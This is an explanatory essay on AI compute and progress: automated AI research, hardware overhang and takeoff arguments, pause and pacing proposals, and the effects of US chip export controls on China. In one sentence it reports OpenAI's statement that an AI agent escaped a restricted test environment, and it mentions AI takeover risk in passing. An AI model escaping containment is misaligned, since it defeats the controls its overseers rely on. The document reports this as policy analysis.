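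Agents also seem to run out of easy improvements. The research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human work kept producing improvements for longer. Some gains also have a fixed limit. For example, a kernel that reaches half of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

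The loop has probably become stronger since early 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. On this evidence, AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it could become so without a dramatic breakthrough.

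### How compute can weaken or strengthen the loop

Cunningham and colleagues keep training compute fixed in this calculation, but a shortage of chips could still weaken two of the links. Better AI would raise research effort less if developers could not run more experiments. Better algorithms would raise capability less if, like the transformer, they give their full benefit only in larger training runs. In an extreme version of the model, if compute stays fixed, capability eventually stops rising no matter how good the algorithms become.

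The need for people can also slow AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the research tasks that only people can do, and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Cheaper AI provides more labour for the tasks AI can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that need a person.

More chips, however, would add a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as part of such a cycle. When Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, the software loop no longer has to reach 1 by itself. They assume compute grows in proportion to economic output, which is doubtful while memory is in short supply. This loop is therefore likely to matter more over a decade than over a year or two.

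Automation could also change how much hardware matters. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, doubling compute today would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. After a thousandfold increase in AI labour, doubling compute would double research effort if σ is 0.5, because compute for experiments would be almost the only limit, but would raise it by less than 3% if σ is 2. After AI takes over research, people who make faster chips could therefore have much more influence on AI progress than they do now, or almost none, depending on σ.

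## Whether faster hardware progress makes AI more dangerous

Chip engineers' work speeds up AI progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this probably makes the world more dangerous. Part of his argument is about hardware overhang, a stock of chips large enough to run or improve powerful AI at scale as soon as the software exists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later used the same idea to argue for building powerful AI soon, before more chips accumulate.

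### Bostrom's argument

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarised chapter 14's discussion of hardware in *Superintelligence 27* (2015). Faster hardware makes powerful AI arrive sooner, so researchers have less time to learn how to control it. Delay is also risky, because a war or a pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom calls this a state risk, which grows with time spent in a dangerous situation. The danger from AI is mainly a step risk, which comes from going through a transition once and doesn't grow with the time spent waiting for it.

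Bostrom thinks the state risk is small in comparison. If it were 0.1% a year, for example, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if better preparation lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

More computing power also lets developers use brute force to find a system that works, without knowing why it works or when it will fail. Researchers already understand trained neural networks only in part, so slower chips would no longer prevent this problem, though faster chips can make it worse.

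A larger overhang would speed up takeoff, the move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People would have less time to respond, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Bostrom sees one advantage in this, since the leading project would be more likely to get so far ahead that it had no rivals to race against. People who consider concentration of power one of the main dangers of AI would see that as another disadvantage.

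Cheaper hardware also helps small projects compete, and Bostrom expects them to care less about safety. So far small projects have not become competitive at the frontier, because the largest developers spend their savings on larger training runs. But any fixed level of capability has become much cheaper to reach. Bostrom's point therefore applies better to dangers that begin at a certain level of capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, than to those from the most advanced systems.

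One benefit of hardware progress has been the internet, which helped people find each other and discuss AI risk. Bostrom thinks existing computers are good enough for this, and concludes that faster hardware is probably bad from an impersonal perspective, which gives future people as much weight as present ones.

### Other risks, unforeseen benefits and people alive today

Grace also recorded the views of Kenzi Amodei, who thought Bostrom was probably right about hardware but questioned two of his reasons. One objection involves the Great Filter, an extremely hard step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads through space. Such a step must exist because nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation around any of the roughly 10²² stars that astronomers can detect.

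If the Great Filter lies in humanity's future, something will probably stop humanity too. An AI that takes over and spreads through space is an unlikely candidate, because other civilisations' AIs would be visible. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would deserve more weight, and waiting would do more harm than Bostrom assumes.

Members of the reading group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The filter may also lie in the past, for example at the origin of life. The objection is a reason to doubt that waiting carries little risk, but it includes no estimate of that risk.

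Amodei also doubted that anyone can tell when the world has enough computing power. People in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty. The years since 2014 support this objection, because people have found enormous new uses for faster chips. But the main new use is AI, so most of the benefits come with the risk that Bostrom wanted to delay.

Faster progress looks better on a person-affecting view, which in this debate gives weight mainly to people who are already alive, because many of them will die before advanced technology can save them. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI could have saved them all, a year's delay would be worthwhile on this view only if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

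Someone who thinks a year of extra work would remove a tenth of the risk would still choose to wait if they put the risk at 20%, because it would fall by two percentage points, but not if they put it at 2%. Grace adds that people with a person-affecting view should become more careful once very long lives look achievable, because those already alive would then have much more to lose.

### Whether chips or software arrive last

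A stock of chips can make takeoff sharp only if it exists before the software does. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what would follow if the hardware came first. It starts from a forecast by several AI researchers that computers would match the brain's processing power within a few decades, that cheap machines of that power would lead to human-level AI within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

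Critics attacked the middle step, because having a fast machine doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their work, noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. New ideas might have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

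Suppose that one copy of a human-level AI needs a million H100-equivalents to run, and that a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If the software is ready first, the developer starts one copy as soon as it can afford that many chips, and a second about nine months later. If the software arrives five years after the developer has enough chips for one copy, it can run almost 100 copies on the first day (2.5⁵ ≈ 98).

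Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI developed early would take off about as fast as hardware improves, while AI developed late would take off sharply. Sandberg thought it hard to argue that late AI would take off gradually. A sharp takeoff would leave society unprepared and give the leading developers a strong reason to neglect safety. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, but asked who would want to do that.

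Two of the harms Bostrom lists partly exclude each other, which weakens his case a little. If chips are the last obstacle to AI, faster hardware brings AI sooner but leaves little overhang. If software is the last obstacle, faster hardware increases the overhang but does not bring AI much sooner.

Chips look more like the last obstacle in 2026 than they did in 2010. Rental prices for AI chips have risen, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers have few idle chips for a new system to take over.

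But a shortage of chips for training can still leave plenty for running the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, point out that the training chips become available once training ends. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations per token. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly the computing power that trained Grok 4, could generate about 50 million tokens a second at peak speed, enough to run a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Even if slow memory reduced that to a tenth, 100,000 copies could start work at once.

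The first copies might also find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips do more. Early AI would then improve faster than the chip supply grows, contrary to what Shulman and Sandberg expected. How much faster depends on how much progress AI researchers can make without more chips for experiments.

### Several meanings of "overhang"

People in this debate use "overhang" for at least five different things:

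| What is waiting | What would release it |
|---|---|
| Chips that could run many copies of a powerful AI | Software for such an AI |
| Chips that developers may not use for training during a pause | The end of the pause |
| Training runs larger than anyone has yet paid for | A developer willing to spend more |
| Possible improvements to inefficient algorithms | AI that can do AI research |
| Abilities of existing models that few people use | Better products and more experienced users |

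AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* covers only the chips that could run many copies of a new AI. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "capability overhang" for the unused abilities of existing models. More chips can increase the first overhang while reducing the second, because they add to the stock that a new AI could take over but also let more people use existing models.

Someone who wants to avoid an overhang should therefore specify which kind. Building AI early could limit the number of chips available to run it, but the first system's algorithms would probably also be less efficient, with more room for improvement. A pause in training can leave chips unused even if the software for powerful AI is still far away.

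### Building AI soon to avoid an overhang

In his February 2023 essay on OpenAI's strategy, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt. He wrote that building human-level AI sooner was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

The argument assumes that the stock of chips would grow during any delay, whatever AI developers do. It also assumes that developers would use most of the available computing power if they moved quickly, and that researchers learn more from a gradual takeoff than from extra years of preparation.

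A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics saw a contradiction, because if plentiful chips make takeoff dangerous, producing vastly more of them makes it more dangerous and removes the reason for hurrying.

Altman could reply that no chips would sit idle, because AI would use them as soon as factories made them. But chips that serve customers can still be switched to running a more powerful system once someone has trained it. Altman may also think the benefits of AI outweigh the danger of a larger overhang. That would be consistent, but he would then need to justify the hurry by arguing for those benefits. The 2024 plan suggests that Altman was not basing his decisions on fear of an overhang, though it does not refute the 2023 argument.

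Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that racing ahead would be suicidal, go further and call the argument Altman's "excuse". They also reject it on its merits, arguing that intelligence may have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual by human standards but quick in evolutionary terms, and other animals could not adapt to it. An AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon design algorithms and chips that made it possible to run a thousand faster AIs.

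Their other objection does not depend on thresholds. Nobody knows how to train an AI that reliably cares about what its designers intend, and they see no reason why encountering smarter systems as early as possible would solve that. Altman could still be right if safety researchers need advanced systems to study, but he would then have to show that they can learn enough before the next system arrives, which avoiding an overhang does not ensure.

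### What a three-year pause would do

If governments banned the training of more capable models for three years and then lifted the ban completely, the stock of chips available afterward would depend on what chipmakers had done in the meantime.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of them new that year. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, puts the total at 20.2 million at the end of March 2026. The two figures may be so close because the later one counts chips when they enter service rather than when they are sold.

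If the number added each year rose 2.5-fold annually, the rate that Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports for recent sales, the stock after three years would be:

20 + (13 × 2.5) + (13 × 2.5²) + (13 × 2.5³) ≈ 337 million

The table compares this with slower growth and assumes that every chip keeps working. The last column estimates how much the extra chips alone would raise the capability of the best models. It uses Ho and colleagues' finding that ten times more training compute adds 0.39 units, and assumes that training compute grows in proportion to the stock of chips.

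| New chips per year | Stock after three years | Growth | Gain in capability from chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 2.5× a year | 337 million | 17× | 0.48 units |
| Rise 1.49× a year (better chips, flat spending) | 111 million | 5.6× | 0.29 units |
| Stay at 13 million | 59 million | 3× | 0.18 units |
| None | 20 million | 1× | 0 |

In the same study, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or 1.65 units in three years. With the fastest chip growth and no progress in algorithms, developers would recover 0.48 units soon after the ban ended, but would still be about two years behind where they would have been without the ban.

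The result changes if research on algorithms and data continues during the pause. Such research contributed about 0.30 units a year, so three years would add 0.90. With the gain from the new chips, the total would be 1.38 units, about two and a half times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Developers might make that jump within months, in which case the three-year pause would have delayed AI by only about six months.

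These figures are rough because estimates of what algorithms contribute vary enormously. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly during the pause, since researchers could not test them in full-scale training runs. But developers could put a larger share of the world's chips into training once the ban ended. The calculation still suggests that continued research would weaken a ban on large training runs more than new chips would.

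Even a sharp jump would not necessarily make the pause worse than no pause. Society would have had three more years to prepare, though with less capable models to study. The pause would do harm if safety researchers learned less in those years than they would have from gradual progress.

Chip growth of 2.5-fold a year is also hard to imagine during a training ban. To sustain it, companies would have to add 203 million H100-equivalents in the third year, almost 16 times as many as in 2025. Even if price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, annual chip spending would have to grow from $196 billion to more than $900 billion.

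Investors had doubts about spending on that scale even without a ban. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a market crash in November 2026 that wiped out about $3 trillion in value, and attributes it to fears that AI will not earn enough to justify its costs. A month earlier, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

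If chip production also stopped, there would be no new stock to release, and factories could not quickly make up for the lost years. Ignoring wear matters most in this case, because chips that failed would not be replaced and the stock would shrink.

### Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress to find out how common overhangs are. It looked for a technology whose progress stopped for outside reasons, such as war or regulation, while an important input kept improving. If the overhang argument is right in general, progress should have jumped back to its old trend afterward.

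The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. These engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

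Optical cables show the expected pattern more clearly, but their progress paused because the next generation needed three technical improvements at once. Alcohol consumption in the United States was lower after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that producers returned with much cheaper methods.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Bans tend to last, or to leave strict rules behind. In 1974, for example, American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines followed. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return quickly. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input will improve more slowly too.

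AI may be an exception. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This objection was more convincing when games and other products paid for much of the progress in chips. AI now uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a complete halt to AI would hurt chipmakers badly. A ban on training alone would hurt them less, because about half of OpenAI's computing power already goes to running models.

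The historical evidence is also weaker than the several hundred graphs suggest, because very few of those technologies stopped for outside reasons while their inputs kept improving. The search is a good reason not to expect a full return to trend after every pause, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a pause that leaves chip demand and AI research mostly intact.

### Limiting capability while chips accumulate

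In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI that would give safety priority over avoiding an overhang. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

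OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of its prediction loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a shared basis for safety standards and reports some of the company's results.

If developers learned to train better models with fewer chips, a limit on computing power would gradually allow more capable AI, but a limit on perplexity would still work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure for this reason.

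But chips could keep accumulating while developers waited at a limit. The longer they waited, the further a developer could jump by breaking the agreement, and the more tempting it would be to break it. Setting the limits close together would make each jump smaller for developers that obey the rules, but would not stop one that ignores them. Constantin reports that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

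The proposal at least shows that a company can stop while others continue. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Altman's worry in 2023 about an overhang was an argument against such delays.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI by changing how companies use their chips. AI companies would publish how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would check the figures. Companies would then move most of their computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for improving AI, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

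Larsen and Dean's plan does not reduce the stock of chips, so it too can leave an overhang. In one of their examples, research on making AI more capable falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. If the rule later ended, the company could more than triple the computing power for that research almost at once, without buying any chips. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

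Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) distinguishes such pacing from a pause. He thinks stopping AI progress and later resuming it in a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve. A government that lifted restrictions gradually could release an overhang over several years, but it would have to resist pressure from companies that have expensive chips and a lot to gain from using them.

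### The case for more chips

Faster hardware probably raises the risk from AI somewhat, mainly because it brings powerful systems sooner. The danger of a hardware overhang is less certain, since it depends on which input arrives last and on whether companies keep buying chips they may not fully use. A person could accept all of this and still favour faster hardware because of its benefits.

OpenAI writes that advanced AI could speed up the development of medicines, strengthen critical infrastructure and solve scientific problems that have gone unsolved for generations. OpenAI profits if the public believes this, but the benefits are plausible, and with each year of delay some people would die or suffer worse health. Cheaper chips would also help even if models didn't improve, because more people could afford to use the current ones.

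Thompson argues that AI agents use so much computing power that the world needs all the capacity companies are building. He also doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify slowing down, and notes that a slower pace would benefit the leading AI companies commercially by giving them time to turn existing abilities into products. MacCarthy and Klaus see the same gap between what models can do and how people use them, but they expect slower growth of data centres to help developers by making them concentrate on useful applications. If they are right, society would lose less from slower hardware progress than one would expect from the growth figures.

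More chips could also support safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, shifting more computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts.

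The gain Gan describes comes from dividing the chips differently, which a larger supply does not ensure. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before any reallocation, 64% of computing power goes to making AI more capable and 4% to other research, including safety. If the company divided 100 new chips the same way, 64 would bring the danger sooner by making AI more capable, and at most four would help researchers understand that danger. More chips would make it easier to spare some for safety, but a company could already give safety a larger share of the chips it has.

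Supporters of faster hardware also point to national advantage. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI improves, this advantage lets the United States run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. A country that fears a rival's AI more than its own therefore has a reason to want more chips.

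Parrack argues that the United States' nine-to-one lead is large enough for it to slow down. The advantage comes from having more computing power than a rival, so faster chips that both countries can use would leave the ratio unchanged. Better hardware strengthens the American position only while China cannot buy it, make it or rent it abroad.

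## Restricting access to chips and what it has done

AI chips are physical, so governments can count them, and only a few companies can make them, so a state with power over those companies can limit who gets computing power. Limiting algorithms is much harder, because anyone who has one can copy it. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, yet in 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones. The controls are an imperfect test of whether having fewer chips slows AI progress.

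### An early proposal to slow Moore's law

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay since updated several times, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that governments could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories. Gwern reasoned that changes in Moore's law affect what software people can create, including AI. In Gwern's view, governments can influence Moore's law because the chip industry is concentrated in a few places and its factories are highly vulnerable to governments, though not to small groups such as terrorists.

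Gwern supported the second step by pointing to the cost of fabs. About 20 manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre technology, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. One fab that TSMC was planning would cost $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Gwern argued that progress would slow even if regulation drove production into smaller, scattered fabs, because chips are cheaper when a factory makes a lot of them and scattering production would raise prices.

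Gwern acknowledged in the essay that such a policy would do great harm. Processors would become more expensive, especially for poor countries, and slower economic growth kills people. Gwern wrote that only a very solid case could justify this, but did not try to make one and asked only whether the policy could work.

Gwern's essay discusses delaying a different danger from today's, brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software and would need enormous computing power. Gwern expected AI designed from scratch to depend more on new ideas, so slower chips would have made such AI more likely to arrive before emulation. AI has since turned out to need enormous computing power too, so the argument that slower chips would delay emulation now also applies to AI.

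### How the US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from passing or failing only because its designer chose shorter numbers. If the result differs between number formats, the highest result counts.

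The rules have changed often, and not always towards more control:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters, and smaller chips need a licence if they have a high TPP for their area |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries |
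| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% cut |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Chip designers responded to the first version of the rules within weeks. Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all of the originals' arithmetic speed. The 2023 change restricted these versions too.

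A second set of rules covers the machines that make chips. The October 2022 controls restricted American equipment and services for factories that make advanced chips in China. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines there, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted more equipment in 2023. These rules work slowly because a factory can keep using machines it already owns, but they limit how many chips China can make.

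The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, which the rules on shipping did not forbid, and BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls like this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Suppliers already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

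Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or just under three racks of Nvidia's B300s. At peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 21 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and small experiments but is too low for training a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as unrestricted when its designer is not on an approved list. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

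### How much computing power China has

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's data on chip imports (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If China's 10% share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, China had about 2 million.

China's own production of AI chips is far smaller than Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has only about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

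Somala and Bye trace much of this to the equipment rules. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Chinese versions will probably not be ready until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, numbers with fewer bits, and stacked layers of circuits. But Nvidia is improving in the same ways, and should start stacking its logic dies two years before Huawei does in its AI chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

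Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. They have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way in 2026, and before the new rule they were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian site citing the *South China Morning Post*. Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up, so China's 10% excludes the rented million, which would raise the computing power available to Chinese companies by about half.

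Smuggling is much harder to measure. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More recently, a headline in The Information, a technology news site, connected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to over $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At $26,000 to $43,000 a chip, that would buy 160,000 to 270,000 chips, or fewer if the $7 billion included servers. Smuggling on this scale would matter a great deal to a single Chinese developer, but rented chips probably add more to China's total.

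### How far behind Chinese models are

China's leading developers mostly release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

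The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other measurements give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

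Public tests may understate how far behind some models are, because developers can prepare their models for the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public but by eight to ten months when they were private.

Chips are not the only reason for these gaps. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi.

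### Why the gap is months and not years

A gap of a few months is close to what one would expect if China has a seventh of America's computing power. Ho and colleagues found that ten times more training compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and that the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year. If both countries had equally good algorithms and data, and used the same share of their chips for training, a sevenfold difference in compute would put China about 0.33 units, or seven months, behind. A 25-fold difference, like that between Huawei and Nvidia, would put it about a year behind.

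These are rough predictions, and frontier progress has sped up since the data behind them was collected. When progress is faster, the same gap in capability amounts to fewer months, which could explain part of the narrowing in cybersecurity. But a short delay is not evidence that chips don't matter. Capability grows with the logarithm of compute, so when AI is improving quickly, even a large shortage of chips causes a delay of only months.

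Chinese developers may also have done better than the national totals suggest because the best of them still had Nvidia chips. In *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter that draws on press reports, Parekh (2026) writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and that this was vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Kimi's success is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot could do without American chips. After BIS announced the new rule, Moonshot gave up a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

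Another likely reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. It lets a developer benefit from a rival's training run without paying for all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more strictly in September 2026. According to Parekh, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated in October that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if distillation became impossible.

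In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, 佘 (2026) argues that distillation doesn't explain much. Moonshot improved Kimi after the American companies had tightened their defences, and it attributes the leap in performance to its own inventions, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient form of attention. This is some evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy, but it isn't decisive, because K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after the defences were tightened, and Moonshot could have trained it partly on outputs collected earlier.

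More efficient methods certainly help Chinese developers, but they explain their fast progress better than they explain a small gap with American companies. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a method, American companies can use it on many more chips. A more efficient method narrows the gap only while it stays secret, or if it helps small training runs more than large ones.

The controls have also had less time to work than their starting date suggests. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023, and Epoch AI found that developers publish their last frontier model trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Chips bought before the rules tightened could therefore still train competitive models in 2026. Those chips become less useful with each new Nvidia generation, so the same rules should hurt Chinese developers more over time.

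The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese AI by months, and that they would have slowed it more without rented chips and distillation. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. A wider gap in 2027 would support this reading, but we could not tell how much of the change was due to the rule on rented chips, because the American companies tightened their defences against distillation at almost the same time.

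Model rankings also do not show how a chip shortage limits the number of copies of a model a country can run. A Chinese company with a fraction of an American company's chips cannot serve as many customers or run as many AI researchers, even if its model is as good. Publishing the weights gets around part of this, because users abroad can run the model on their own hardware.

### Whether the controls make the world safer

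Controls on China differ from Gwern's proposal, which would slow chip progress everywhere. While memory and other parts are scarce, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company goes to someone else, often an American AI developer, so the world's total computing power hardly changes. The controls may slow the second-placed country while slightly speeding up the leader. Whether this lowers the risk depends on what American companies do with their lead, which Parrack argues they could use to take more care.

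Critics of the controls fear escalation. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023, and exports of several rare earths in 2025. Each government can cite the other's restrictions as a reason to add more of its own, which makes agreements on AI safety harder to reach. Some critics also argue that China has less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it can't get the best Taiwanese chips. Supporters reply that the United States and China were rivals before the controls, and that China is more likely to negotiate about AI if it can't expect to win a race. Both arguments are plausible, and the evidence since 2022 doesn't clearly support one over the other.

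Another objection is that restrictions create the industry they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia chips, they have to buy from Huawei, and the revenue pays for better Huawei chips. But Parekh reports that the Chinese government has itself blocked Nvidia imports and pressed companies to buy domestic chips. This weakens the objection, since a government that wants its own chip industry will support it whether or not the United States sells. Somala and Bye also expect no catch-up before 2030, because money cannot quickly replace the machines China lacks. The objection is more convincing for the 2030s, because if China then makes its own advanced machines, the United States will have lost both the market and its means of control.

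Other critics object that the controls concentrate power in a few American companies. Five of them already hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, and the November rule favours them. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to get advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while an American company building there is exempt. Defenders of the controls can answer that AI power in the hands of the Chinese state would be worse, but that is a reason to restrict China and does not justify giving a few American companies more of the world's computing power.

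### Nvidia's position

Nvidia is the most prominent proponent of the argument that export controls spur Chinese industry, and it has a clear financial interest in that argument. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors, and said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. More broadly, Nvidia argues that the United States gains more if developers everywhere, including in China, depend on American technology.

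That position became harder to defend in late 2026. On 17 November Nvidia announced it was halting all sales to China. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

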